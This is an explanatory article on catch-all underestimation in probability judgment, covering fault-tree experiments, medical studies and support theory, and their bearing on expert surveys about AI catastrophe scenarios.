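# Underestimating "Other" When Experts Assign Probabilities to Listed AI Failure Scenarios

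## Lists of failures and the category called "other"

Catch-all underestimation is the tendency to assign too little probability to the category, usually labelled "other" or "none of the above", that covers everything a list doesn't name. Psychologists first measured the effect in 1978, with a list of reasons why a car might not start, and later found it among physicians and managers. It matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) because researchers have used similar lists to collect expert opinion on AI disasters.

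In a 2020 survey, AI safety researchers had to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some comparably permanent loss of humanity's prospects. They then divided 100% among five scenarios that might explain it and a sixth option, "other". Suppose a researcher assigned 30%, 20%, 20%, 12% and 8% to the five scenarios and 10% to "other". The researcher could read and picture each of the five scenarios, but "other" had to cover every route to catastrophe that the survey's designers left out, including routes that nobody has described yet. We can't tell from the answers alone whether the 10% was a considered judgment about all those routes or simply what remained after the researcher had rated the five scenarios.

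Attention and money tend to follow experts' risk estimates. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 risks from AI, partly to "help decision-makers allocate finite resources accordingly". A funder or regulator can commission research on a named scenario or test AI systems for it, but it is much harder to run a programme on "other". If experts assign too little probability to "other", the named scenarios seem to cover more of the danger than they do, and the case for searching beyond them seems weaker than it should.

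### Fault trees and the catch-all

The research began with fault trees, which are diagrams of the possible causes of a failure. The engineer puts the failure at the top and works backwards to what could have caused it, then to the causes of those causes. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, in its *Fault Tree Handbook* of 1981, compared this to the work of Sherlock Holmes, who reconstructs events from the evidence. In *Fault Trees* (2012), a reprint of their 1978 paper on the car, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein described such trees as a way of sorting "things that could go wrong" into functional categories.

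No list of this kind is complete. The Commission's handbook calls it "simply impossible" to identify every hazard in a system of any complexity. NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002) restricts a tree to the faults the analyst considers realistic. A list whose probabilities must add up to 100% therefore needs a last line for whatever is missing, called the catch-all or, among psychologists, also the residual.

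An engineer can sometimes estimate the size of the "other" category from experience. The *Fault Tree Handbook* gives the example of an amplifier that can fail in 30 ways. Past experience with the part attributes 90% of its failures to one of them, 5% to another, and 5% to the remaining 28 together, which make up "other". To be safe, the analyst also treats all 28 as capable of causing the whole system to fail. An expert on AI catastrophes has no comparable record.

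Leaving out the "other" line can make a calculation badly wrong, as another example in the handbook shows. An analysis covers faults with a probability of about 1 in 1,000 and ignores rarer ones at about 1 in 10,000. The designers then duplicate the vulnerable parts so that two of the listed faults must coincide to cause a failure, and the calculated probability drops to 1 in a million. The ignored faults still have a probability of about 1 in 10,000, so the system is about a hundred times more likely to fail than the calculation implies, and any failure will probably happen "in a way not considered". As engineers reduce the risk from listed faults, unlisted faults make up a larger share of the remaining risk.

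Some questionnaires about AI have no "other" option. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models about human extinction or permanent disempowerment and its most likely cause. The models had to choose one of four causes: malicious use, an AI race, organisational failures or loss of control over AI. Loss of control received 88% of the answers. Because the result compares only these four causes, it doesn't show how the models would have treated a fifth option.

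### The pruning test

In most cases of interest nobody knows the correct figure for "other", so the 1978 experiment looked for an inconsistency between two groups' answers. One group received the full list, and the other received a list from which the experimenter had removed, or "pruned", some of the named branches. The removed causes could still occur, so they now belonged under "other". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) states that, if the answers are consistent, "other" on the short list should equal "other" on the full list plus everything the full-list group assigned to the missing branches.

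In this illustration, the AI expert's invented answers now stand for the average answers of a group. The experimenter removes scenarios C, D and E.

| | Full list | Short list, consistent | Short list, catch-all too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario A | 30% | 30% | 45% |
| Scenario B | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Scenario C | 20% | removed | removed |
| Scenario D | 12% | removed | removed |
| Scenario E | 8% | removed | removed |
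| Other | 10% | 50% | 25% |

On the full list, C, D and E together receive 40% and "other" receives 10%. Without those three scenarios "other" should receive 50%. Suppose that the second group gives it 25%. The catch-all has risen by 15 points when it should have risen by 40, so the share transferred is 15/40, or 37.5%. The other 25 points have gone to A and B, which climb from 50% to 75% although nothing about them has changed. In general:

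share transferred = ("other" on the short list − "other" on the full list) ÷ (total for the removed branches on the full list)

A share of 100% is consistent. Anything lower is catch-all underestimation, or pruning bias.

In this example, the bottom of the scale is a share transferred of about 17%, which people would reach even if they forgot C, D and E altogether. If they scaled up their remaining three answers to total 100%, they would write 50%, 33.3% and 16.7%, and "other" would rise from 10% to 16.7% through arithmetic alone. A group at 37.5% has recovered some of what the experimenter took away, though well under half.

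The rule applies to group averages, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The same is not true of medians, so a survey that reports only medians can look inconsistent even if every respondent was consistent.

When people are randomly assigned to lists and the groups are large enough, a failed test shows that the two groups' answers cannot both be right, but not which group is wrong. The people with the short list may have failed to think of C, D and E, in which case 25% is too low. Or the people with the full list may have overrated C, D and E because they saw them on the page, and the true figure for everything outside A and B may be closer to 25% than to 50%. Only known frequencies can settle this. The test directly measures only a mismatch, so calling the result "underestimation" goes slightly beyond the evidence.

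Respondents might also treat the list as a hint. If the designers left a cause out, a sensible reader may conclude that it was minor and give "other" a lower probability. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) considered a version of this objection in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*. They doubted that it could explain everything, because they found a strong effect even among physicians who knew that colleagues were judging different outcomes. However, each of those physicians judged only one outcome. A printed list of causes looks much more like a deliberate selection, so the objection still has some force there.

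### Dividing 100% or judging each scenario separately

Pruning folds named causes into a general category. Unpacking does the reverse, replacing a general description of an event with a list of the specific ways it can happen. In an example from Redelmeier and colleagues, "death due to an accident" becomes death due to a traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident. Both descriptions cover the same deaths, yet people generally give the longer one a higher probability. Tversky and Koehler based a general theory of probability judgment on this effect in *Support Theory* (1994). They call it subadditivity when people judge a whole to be less probable than the sum of its parts judged separately.

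What the error looks like depends on how the question is put. Redelmeier and colleagues tried both of the common ways on physicians.

In the first study, 59 hospital physicians at Stanford read about a young woman with abdominal pain, on the understanding that she had only one condition. Half of them divided 100% among two diagnoses and "none of the above". The other half divided 100% among the same two diagnoses, three more, and "none of the above". On the short list, "none of the above" received 50% on average. On the long list, the three extra diagnoses and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities but together received 69%. Because each list had to total 100%, the two diagnoses named on both lists received 19 points more on the short one. One of them, gastroenteritis, averaged 31% on the short list and 16% on the long one.

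In the second study, each physician judged only one possibility, so nothing required the answers to add up to 100%. Fifty-two physicians in Tel Aviv read about a 67-year-old man admitted with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes: death in hospital, death within a year after leaving, survival for between one and ten years, or survival for longer than that. Exactly one of these must happen, so the four averages should have added up to about 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which makes 164%. Although the page had no line marked "other", each physician was implicitly weighing one outcome against all the rest, and on average they gave the rest too little probability. All four averages were also higher than the published frequencies for these outcomes, which shows that the physicians overestimated whichever outcome they were asked about.

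Saeri and colleagues also had their experts judge risks one at a time. For each risk, an expert divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, with no constraint on the total across risks. On average, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Those 18 figures alone add up to at least 180%, which is not a mistake in itself because, unlike the outcomes of a heart attack, several AI risks can materialise together, and the categories overlap (an AI-assisted bioweapon would fit into two of them). The sum therefore cannot be used to work out how much asking about each risk separately inflated the answers.

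### Conditional breakdowns and bottom-up totals

Researchers use such answers to produce two kinds of estimate. One is a conditional breakdown, which divides 100% among scenarios on the assumption that a catastrophe has happened, as the AI expert at the start had to do. It doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is. If the catch-all is too small, the named scenarios are too large by the same amount, but the overall risk doesn't change. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% can raise the combined share of A and B from 50% to 75% without changing that 10%.

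A bottom-up total is an overall risk figure that an analyst obtains by adding or combining estimates for listed scenarios. This total can change depending on which scenarios the analyst lists. Suppose the same 10% chance of catastrophe is divided as in the full list, with 3 percentage points for A, 2 for B, 4 for C, D and E together, and 1 for everything else. A second analyst lists only A and B and makes an allowance for everything else. If that allowance includes the 1 point for everything else but only 37.5% of the 4 points for C, D and E, it is 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 points, and the total is 3 + 2 + 2.5 = 7.5%. The missing 2.5 points are left out of the total, whereas a conditional breakdown would have assigned them to A and B. Similarly, in the car research, Slovic and colleagues report that people who saw a pruned tree thought a car was less likely to fail to start, for any reason, than people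 who saw the full tree did.

Asking about scenarios separately can also make the total too high. If experts overrate each scenario when they consider it, as the physicians did with the heart attack, a longer list produces a larger sum. Overlapping scenarios inflate the sum further because the analyst counts the same catastrophe twice. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading their results as a high probability that at least one catastrophe will occur. They did not ask for that probability, and they expect the catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. To judge whether a bottom-up total is more likely to be too high or too low, an analyst needs to know how long the list was, whether it had a catch-all and how the experts answered.

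*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the missing routes a place in the sum. Let E stand for a permanent existential loss and C for a specified AI catastrophe. Then

P(E) = P(E and C) + P(E without C)

The second term covers cases such as a gradual change in institutions that permanently strips people of meaningful agency without a catastrophe of the specified kind. The two terms cannot overlap, so they can be added. But the second is still a catch-all, and whoever estimates it has to assign a probability to routes that the first term does not describe.

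## Experiments that removed named causes from a list

In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues gave college students a chart of reasons a car might not start. The students had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a minute or more because the engine would not start, and estimate how many of the delays came from each branch.

### The car that would not start

The full tree had six named branches: too little battery charge, a defective starting system, a defective fuel system, a defective ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief. Each was divided into smaller causes, such as lights left on, an engine flooded with fuel or faulty spark plugs. A seventh branch was labelled "All Other Problems". In the instructions, which Slovic and colleagues reprint, the students also read that the named categories "probably don't cover all possibilities".

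Ninety-three students worked from this full tree. Another 29 received a tree with only the battery, fuel and other-engine branches (the "battery tree"), and 26 received one with only starting, ignition and mischief (the "ignition tree"). Both pruned trees still ended in "All Other Problems". Fischhoff and colleagues then repeated the study, using the full tree and the battery tree, with professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

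These were the average answers, with a dash where a branch was missing:

| | Students, full tree | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, full tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 93 | 29 | 26 | 13 | 16 |
| Battery | 26.4% | 43.2% | – | 41.0% | 48.3% |
| Starting system | 19.5% | – | 35.7% | 10.8% | – |
| Fuel system | 19.3% | 30.9% | – | 9.6% | 22.9% |
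| Ignition system | 14.4% | – | 34.3% | 24.8% | – |
| Other engine problems | 7.6% | 11.6% | – | 5.1% | 7.3% |
| Mischief | 5.1% | – | 7.3% | 2.5% | – |
| All other problems | 7.8% | 14.0% | 22.7% | 6.0% | 21.5% |

On the full tree, the students gave 39.0% to starting, ignition and mischief together and 7.8% to "other". Students with the battery tree should therefore have given "other" 46.8%, but they gave it 14.0%. The same sums for all three pruned groups give the share transferred:

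| | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed branches, as judged on the full tree | 39.0% | 53.3% | 38.1% |
| "Other", if consistent | 46.8% | 61.1% | 44.1% |
| "Other", actual answer | 14.0% | 22.7% | 21.5% |
| Share transferred | 16% | 28% | 41% |
| Share transferred by someone who forgot the removed branches | 13% | 17% | 10% |

The last row shows the minimum rise, the part that comes from arithmetic alone. The students given the battery tree barely exceeded it. If they had not thought of starter motors, ignition faults or vandals at all, they would have assigned 43.2% to the battery, 31.6% to fuel, 12.4% to other engine problems and 12.8% to "other". Their actual averages were 43.2%, 30.9%, 11.6% and 14.0%, all within 1.2 points of those figures.

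Slovic and colleagues' conclusion that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind" describes the students with the battery tree almost literally, but it is too strong for the other two groups, who recovered a fair amount of what was missing. The gap between 16% and 28% could be chance, since both groups of students were small, or it could reflect which branches were missing. The ignition tree left out the battery, which both students and mechanics gave the largest share on the full tree, and a flat battery is hard to forget. A second study replicated the main result. Slovic and colleagues also report that omitting large parts of the diagram had little influence on how complete people judged it to be.

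The pruning test doesn't show which group of students was wrong, but the mechanics' answers help show this. On the full tree, the mechanics gave 44.1% to all causes outside the battery, fuel and other-engine branches. Students with the full tree gave those causes 46.8%, and students with the battery tree gave them 14.0%. If mechanics know roughly why cars don't start, the students with the battery tree gave these causes far too little probability. This check is only partial, because the mechanics saw the same full tree as the first group of students, and its layout may have influenced both groups in the same way.

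For the battery alone, however, pruning the tree brought the students' estimate much closer to the mechanics' 41.0%, raising it from 26.4% on the full tree to 43.2% on the battery tree. The students seem to have underrated the battery at first, and the pruning happened to offset that error. So an error in the catch-all can sometimes make the estimate for a named cause more accurate.

### Added detail and split branches

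Fischhoff and colleagues also altered trees without removing any causes. Adding detail to the whole tree or to some of its branches changed people's estimates only a little. When they split one branch into two, people judged the same causes to be more important.

The small effect of detail is a little surprising. If people go wrong because they forget causes, a longer list of faults under "fuel system" should remind them of more ways for it to fail, and its share should rise noticeably. Splitting a branch gives people a second line on which to write a number, and perhaps the number of lines matters more than the reminders. Fox and Clemen later built a rival explanation of the pruning results on this idea, arguing that people start from equal shares for all the categories and adjust too little.

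The result for split branches also shows that the probabilities people assign to named items can be wrong, not only the one they assign to "other". People tend to assign a higher total probability to the same set of causes when a list splits those causes into two entries instead of grouping them in one.

### Forgotten causes or reassigned causes

Slovic and colleagues explain the pruning results by availability, which means judging how likely something is by how easily examples of it come to mind. Their main evidence comes from people's estimates of how often various causes of death occur. People judged that accidents kill as many people as diseases do, when diseases killed about 15 times as many. They also wrongly thought homicides were more frequent than deaths from diabetes. Two newspapers the researchers examined had similar biases, with more than three times as many articles about deaths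 from accidents as about deaths from disease. On this account, a pruned tree also makes some examples easier to think of than others. The person sees a dozen ways for a battery to fail and none for a starter motor, so "other" seems to contain almost nothing.

In *Probability and Category Redefinition in the Fault Tree Paradigm* (1988), Hirt and Castellan argued that the same numbers could also arise because people reassign the removed causes to the branches that remain. For example, someone with the battery tree may think of a broken starter motor but count it under "battery", since with either fault the driver can turn the key and find that the engine won't start. Their estimate for "other" then comes out low even though they did think of the starter.

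The categories on the car tree were loose enough to allow this. Cold weather appears twice, once as a cause of a weak battery and once, under other engine problems, as a cause of oil that is too thick. A faulty ignition switch is listed under the starting system, although many people would look for it under ignition. Someone with the full tree can settle such cases by reading the smaller causes under each branch, but someone with a pruned tree can't do this for the missing branches and may assign their causes to a branch that remains.

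If the students forgot the missing causes, they overlooked real ways for the car to fail and would be surprised when the starter motor broke, whereas students who reassigned those causes to other branches had taken them into account. Reassigning them means that the students' answers for those branches cover more than the labels on the tree suggest. Under either explanation, a garage that ordered spare parts by the students' answers would end up with too many batteries.

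Forgetting should enlarge all the remaining answers in the same proportion, as if people had scaled them up to 100%. The averages for the students with the battery tree fit this, since battery, fuel and other engine problems all grew by a factor of between 1.5 and 1.7. Reassignment should mostly enlarge the branches that resemble the missing ones, and the mechanics' averages look more like this. Their figure for the battery rose from 41.0% to 48.3%, while fuel more than doubled, from 9.6% to 22.9%. Some of the mechanics may have counted ignition faults under fuel. Ignition was the largest branch missing from their tree, and a failed spark and a lack of fuel can both leave an engine that turns over without firing. With 13 mechanics in one group and 16 in the other, though, the difference could also come from a few individuals.

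Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested the two explanations together with a third, which they called credibility. Under this explanation, people may trust whoever drew up the tree and assume that anything missing from it is minor.

Russo and Kolzow tested each explanation separately because any of them could produce a low figure for "other." To test credibility, they varied how believable the tree's cover story was. If trust in the list keeps "other" low, a less believable story should raise it. To test availability, they had people generate causes of the fault separately from the probability task, which shows what comes to mind without a list. To test ambiguity, meaning that a cause could fit more than one branch, they had people sort causes into categories. If people put a cause into a branch the designer did not intend, some of the probability that seems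 to be missing from "other" has gone there.

Russo and Kolzow traced none of the underestimation to credibility, even though participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like. Availability was a problem throughout, and they describe it as a "broad threat" to estimates of likelihood. Ambiguity in the causes or categories added to the problem wherever the designers could not remove it.

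So Hirt and Castellan were partly right, and the part of the problem they identified is easier to fix. A designer can define the branches more clearly, say where borderline causes belong, and test the definitions by asking people to sort a few examples, but these steps won't help people think of causes they have missed.

The credibility result also weakens the objection that respondents sensibly took a short list as a hint that the missing causes were unlikely. The original car study had already given reason to doubt this objection, because its students were told that the list was probably incomplete. But a cover story in a psychology experiment has limited authority, and Russo and Kolzow's experiment cannot rule out that a list drawn up by well-known specialists for their colleagues would influence respondents more.

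### Diagnoses with sharper boundaries

A Stanford study by Redelmeier and colleagues tested physicians with a short and a long list of diagnoses for a 22-year-old actress with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. The short list named gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy. The long list added appendicitis, pyelonephritis (a kidney infection) and pelvic inflammatory disease. Diagnoses have clearer boundaries than the parts of a car, so the physicians had less room to count an unlisted cause under a listed one. For example, a doctor who suspects appendicitis is unlikely to count it as gastroenteritis.

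Forgetting is also a poor explanation, at least for appendicitis, which a doctor is unlikely to forget because pain in that part of the abdomen is one of its textbook signs. Redelmeier and colleagues suggest that the longer list could have raised the total for everything outside the first two diagnoses either by reminding physicians of diseases they had overlooked or by giving more prominence to diseases they had already considered. A physician can know that appendicitis is possible and still give it less weight when it is an unnamed part of "none of the above".

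Of the two diagnoses named on both lists, gastroenteritis was given more extra probability on the shorter list than ectopic pregnancy was. Since the answers had to total 100%, the reported averages imply that ectopic pregnancy received about 19% on the short list and 15% on the long one. Gastroenteritis therefore accounted for 15 of the 19 points that the two lost on the longer list. Respondents may assign spare probability more readily to a vague, common complaint than to a specific emergency, but one pair of diagnoses is weak evidence for that.

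Redelmeier and colleagues' study of the 67-year-old heart attack patient separates the effects of memory and attention more clearly. The average probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164% (95% confidence interval, 134% to 194%). The outcomes cover different parts of a single timeline, and the researchers attribute the excess to the way each question drew attention to one part. Forgetting is an unlikely explanation because people don't need to be reminded that a patient who doesn't live for more than ten years must die sooner.

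### Why 78% and 21% matter

A simpler explanation for the 164% may be that people overrate whatever they have to judge, because the question makes them look for reasons why the answer might be yes. If so, the result would have nothing to do with unnamed alternatives.

Redelmeier and colleagues tested whether people overrate whatever outcome they are asked to judge, using the same patient and 149 medical students in Toronto. Half of the students estimated the probability that the patient would survive his hospital stay, and the other half estimated the probability that he would die during it. If people do overrate the outcome they judge, the two averages should add up to more than 100%. In the study with four outcomes, the total exceeded 100% by 64 points, or 16 points per question. With the same excess per question, two questions would add up to about 132%.

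The averages were 78% for survival and 21% for death, for a total of 99%. The 95% confidence interval for the total was 94% to 104%, well below 132%.

The difference comes from the alternatives the students had to weigh against the outcome in the question. The only alternative to dying in hospital is surviving the stay, which is just as easy to picture. But a physician who judges whether the patient will live for more than ten years has to weigh this against death in hospital, within the year and within the decade, all grouped under "anything else". Redelmeier and colleagues conclude that "people overestimate what is specified, not what is under evaluation". Tversky and Koehler's support theory predicts this pattern, and other researchers had found it in several experiments outside medicine.

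It also explains why a separate line for "other" does not solve the problem. Everyone in the car study had to write a number for "all other problems", so they all evaluated the catch-all directly. If evaluation alone inflated estimates, the estimate for "other" should have been too high, but it was too low because "other" was the only line that named no specific problem.

Two answers that total 99% can both be wrong. The physicians in Tel Aviv had put the probability of death in hospital at 14%, which was already higher than the published frequency. The students' 21% for the same patient was further off, even though their two averages were almost perfectly consistent. A group that passes the pruning test can also be wrong in this way.

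The last of the medical studies measured a decision instead of a probability. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students the case of a journalist who had a fever, a headache and tender sinuses, and who took steroids for lupus, an autoimmune disease. All the students read that many diagnoses were possible, but half saw sinusitis as the only example. The other half saw five examples: sinusitis, three disorders affecting the brain that can occur in such a patient, and subdural haematoma (bleeding between the brain and the skull). Of those who saw only sinusitis, 20% recommended a CAT scan of the head, compared with 32% of those who saw the longer list.

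Sinusitis does not normally call for a scan, so the students appear to have given the unnamed diagnoses too little weight when they chose what to do. The objection about hints is harder to dismiss here, because a medical student who reads four alarming diagnoses in an exam-like question may reasonably conclude that whoever wrote it had a scan in mind. The study still shows that changing the list can change what people do, but it is weaker evidence than the other studies that people with the shorter list made a mistake.

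### What expertise changes

Slovic and colleagues call the mechanics "almost as insensitive" to the missing branches as laypeople, but their figures suggest the mechanics were noticeably more sensitive. On the same pruned tree, the mechanics transferred 41% of the missing probability and the students 16%. The difference is larger when both groups are compared with people who forget the removed branches completely. The students did about 3 percentage points better than such people, and the mechanics did about 31 points better.

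The mechanics still did badly in absolute terms, even though failing to start is one of the most ordinary faults a car can have. Out of every 100 such failures, they failed to assign to "other" about 23 that belonged there, compared with about 33 for the students. The removed branches included the ignition system, to which other mechanics had attributed a quarter of all failures.

It is difficult to say whether the physicians did better than the mechanics, because Redelmeier and colleagues report only a combined figure, 69%, for "none of the above" and the three extra diagnoses on the long list. The physicians gave "none of the above" 50% on the short list. If they gave it nothing on the long list, the share transferred was 50/69, or 72%, and any probability they did give it lowers that share. The share would fall to the mechanics' 41% only if they gave it about 37%, which seems high for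 a list that already named five diagnoses. So the physicians, who were house officers (doctors still in training), probably recovered more than the mechanics did. But the study included no laypeople, and a list of diagnoses differs from a list of car faults in too many ways for the comparison to show much about medical expertise.

A fair test of expertise has people with more and less knowledge work on the same problem, as Ofir did in *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000). People who knew more about the subject were more accurate and less biased than people who knew less, but they still did not adjust completely for the causes missing from the fault tree. The mechanics' figures fit this result better than they fit the claim that experts are almost as bad as everyone else. Dubé-Rioux and Russo found that managers also adjusted incompletely.

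It is less clear how far that result applies to other kinds of expert. In *Decision Making*, a chapter on the design and operation of space stations, Fischhoff notes that few studies have examined experts at work in their own fields. He reads the existing studies as suggesting that experts think like everyone else unless they have had the chance to learn judgment as a skill, above all through prompt and unambiguous feedback. He also doubts that ordinary remedies would help much. Where there is evidence, errors of this general kind have mostly persisted even when participants worked harder, had more at stake, received clearer instructions or were better educated.

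By that standard, mechanics are well placed. They replace a part, turn the key and find out within seconds whether they were right, and they do this thousands of times over 15 years. Doctors get slower feedback, and some patients never come back, but a surgeon who removes an appendix can see whether it was inflamed. Other specialists rarely see the event they are estimating. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which seven internationally known geotechnical engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would make its clay foundation fail. Each gave a range meant to have a 50% chance of containing the true height. Three or four of the seven ranges should have contained it, but none did. The study tested overconfidence and did not include a catch-all category, but it shows that even distinguished experts can be overconfident when their judgments go beyond the data.

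People who estimate the causes of an AI catastrophe are in a worse position than the engineers, because no such catastrophe has ever happened, so nobody has been able to learn from one. AI experts know far more about AI than laypeople do, and on Ofir's evidence that should help them remember scenarios that a questionnaire leaves out. But there is no good reason to expect them to do as well as mechanics do with a car.

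The experimenters could name every branch they removed from the car tree, and so could a mechanic who thought for a minute. The pruning test therefore measures how well people allow for known causes that are missing from the list. Fischhoff observes that people are good at keeping track of what they see repeatedly but less good at combining it with inferences about what they have not seen. A real catch-all must also cover causes that nobody has thought of yet, and someone who transferred 100% in a pruning test could still give those causes far too little probability.

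## Support theory: why grouped possibilities lose weight

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* accounts for the low figures for "other" both from the students who seemed not to think of starter motors and from the physicians in the heart attack study, who had nothing to forget. It proposes that people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves, so they may judge the same event more or less likely depending on how it is described.

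### Judging descriptions

Each description, which Tversky and Koehler call a hypothesis, has a number s, its "support". Support stands for the strength of the evidence that the description brings to mind. That evidence can be hard data, such as a homicide rate, or an impression, such as how closely a student resembles a typical engineer, as Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997) explain in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*. When exactly one of two hypotheses must be true, the judged probability of A rather than B is A's share of their combined support:

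P(A,B) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B))

If A has a support of 3 and B a support of 1, people give A 75% and B 25%. The two answers total 100% whatever the supports are, which fits the Toronto students' total of 99%.

With three or more possibilities, at least one side of the comparison is a group, and the support for a group depends on how the question describes it. Suppose that a general description H covers two specific cases, H1 and H2, which cannot both happen. Then

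s(H) ≤ s(H1 or H2) ≤ s(H1) + s(H2)

The first inequality, called the unpacking effect, is that a general description gets no more support than a list of what it covers. In an example from Rottenstreich and Tversky, people gave "homicide" a lower probability than "homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger". In another, they thought a trial was more likely to end in "a not guilty verdict or a hung jury" than to "not result in a guilty verdict", perhaps because some of them had not thought of a hung jury. The effect isn't completely reliable. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001) point out in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings* that Rottenstreich and Tversky predicted it three times and found it twice.

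*Unpacking, Repacking, and Anchoring* (Rottenstreich and Tversky, 1997) revised the theory and introduced the second inequality. In the 1994 version, the support for a list equaled the sum of the support for its parts. In the revision, it can be less, so spelling out a group may recover only some of the support its members would get if people judged each one separately.

In experiments by Koehler and colleagues, college students read about a student who was certainly taking a degree in economics, political science, psychology or sociology. Some judged the probability of economics "rather than another social science", while others judged economics against the three alternatives by name. Different people judged the other subjects in the same way. Across six versions of the story, the average probabilities for the four subjects totalled 138% to 188% with the general wording and 127% to 159%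 with the names. Naming the alternatives lowered the total in every version, but it stayed above 100%. Only 31 people saw the wording with names, so the size of the reduction is uncertain.

### The discount on "everything else"

Koehler and colleagues measure the loss with a discount, w, that lies between 0 and 1. For five scenarios, A to E, the support for "not A" is

s(not A) = w × [s(B) + s(C) + s(D) + s(E)]

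If w is 1, the group has as much support as its four alternatives would have separately, and if w is 0.5, it has half as much.

Suppose that each of the five scenarios has a support of 1 and that w is 0.5. Someone judging scenario A compares its support of 1 with a support of 0.5 × 4 = 2 for everything else, and so gives A a probability of 1/3, or 33.3%. Judging the other four the same way brings the total to 167%. Exactly one of the five must be true, so each should get 20%, for a total of 100%. The total rises to 182% with ten equal scenarios and the same discount, and it approaches 200% (1 ÷ w) as the list grows.

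When people have to divide 100% among the items on a list, the total can't rise, so the discount lowers the figure for "other". Suppose the list names scenarios A, B and C and leaves D and E under "other". Each scenario would have a support of 1 if named, but grouping D and E halves their combined support from 2 to 1. "Other" therefore gets 25% when it should get 40%, and A, B and C rise from 20% to 25% each.

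The share transferred in this example is 25/40, or 62.5%, even though w is 0.5. The two measures differ because w compares "other" with the named scenarios, not with 100%. The ratio of "other" to the named scenarios should be 2 to 3 and is actually 1 to 3, which is half as large. In general:

w = ("other" ÷ named branches, on the short list) ÷ (everything that now belongs under "other" ÷ the same named branches, on the full list)

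The averages from the car study give these values:

| | Students, battery tree | Students, ignition tree | Mechanics, battery tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share transferred | 16% | 28% | 41% |
| w | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

The students with the ignition tree did much better than those with the battery tree on the first measure, but the two groups discounted the missing causes equally on the second. The measures differ because the ignition tree was missing more of the total probability, and the same discount transfers a larger share when more is missing. With fewer than 30 people in each group, the exact match is partly luck, but it leaves little reason to think that one set of missing branches was easier to remember than the other.

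A low w could come from forgetting or inattention, but Koehler and colleagues suggest a third process, in which people merge the alternatives into a single impression and then judge how well the evidence fits it. If someone used a key to burgle a shop and every suspect is an employee, the key is evidence against each suspect. But a detective who compares one employee with "some other employee" may count the key once for each side, although the second side contains several people. Details that fit only one of the others, such as being left-handed, are likely to drop out of the merged impression.

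The form of the question also affects the size of the error. When Koehler and colleagues asked for the probability that a student who had taken a statistics course had each of the four majors, the average answers totalled 187%. When they asked what proportion of such students had each major, the total was 161%. For a course in French literature, the totals were 157% for probabilities and 111% for proportions. The car study found large errors even though it asked for counts out of 100 trips, a kind of question that usually produces smaller errors.

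### Strong scenarios and their alternatives

With a constant w, evidence that makes every possibility look equally more plausible should leave the answers unchanged. If all five supports in the example double from 1 to 2, each scenario still gets 2 ÷ (2 + 0.5 × 8) = 33.3%. Koehler and colleagues expected something different. They thought that a person with good evidence for one possibility would spend less effort on the others, and they proposed the simplest formula with that property:

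w = 1 − βs(A)

Here β is a positive number that researchers estimate from the data. The more support a scenario has, the more people discount its alternatives when judging it. If β is 0.1 and five scenarios each have a support of 2.5, then w is 0.75, each scenario gets 25%, and the total is 125%. If new evidence doubles each scenario's support to 5, w falls to 0.5 and the total rises to 167%. Koehler and colleagues call this rise the enhancement effect.

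They tested it with a murder story, adapted from a P. D. James novel, in which exactly one of four suspects was guilty. Sixty people judged the probability of guilt for two suspects each, once after a short introduction and again after reading more about the suspects' motives and alibis. Another 55 people rated how suspicious the suspects seemed, from 0 to 100, which gave the researchers a separate measure of support.

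| | Probability, less evidence | Probability, more evidence | Suspicion, less evidence | Suspicion, more evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activist | 39% | 57% | 32 | 57 |
| Artist | 37% | 30% | 27 | 23 |
| Scientist | 34% | 40% | 24 | 43 |
| Writer | 33% | 54% | 38 | 60 |
| Total | 143% | 181% | | |

Only the artist seemed less suspicious, because the new evidence included an alibi. The other three seemed more likely to be guilty, although only one of the four could be. In a second story, about embezzlement, the total rose from 167% to 194%.

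These results are good evidence that the total rises, but weaker evidence for the formula. In the crime stories, the estimate of β was not significantly different from zero. The formula's predictions correlated better with people's answers than predictions using a constant w, but were slightly further from those answers on average. The formula did better in the studies of college majors. In the first, its predictions correlated at 0.94 with the average answers, compared with 0.62 for a constant w.

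For a catch-all category, the direction of the effect matters more than the exact formula. A vivid account of a risk can raise the probability people assign to it, both by adding support for that risk and by making them examine everything else less carefully. If specialists keep producing better arguments for each of several rival scenarios, the separate estimates can all rise without anyone noticing that they have become less consistent.

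### A separate weight for each hidden possibility

A single w treats everything inside "not A" alike. Brenner and Koehler (1999), in *Subjective Probability of Disjunctive Hypotheses*, gave each hidden possibility its own weight:

s(not A) = w(B) s(B) + w(C) s(C) + w(D) s(D) + w(E) s(E)

To estimate the weights, they asked 186 students at the University of Waterloo about the five films nominated for the 1998 Oscar for Best Picture. One group divided 100% among all five films at once. The other students first judged a single film, then rated it on qualities such as how funny it was, and then divided the remaining probability among the other four. All the students saw the full list of nominees at the start, so they didn't have to remember any.

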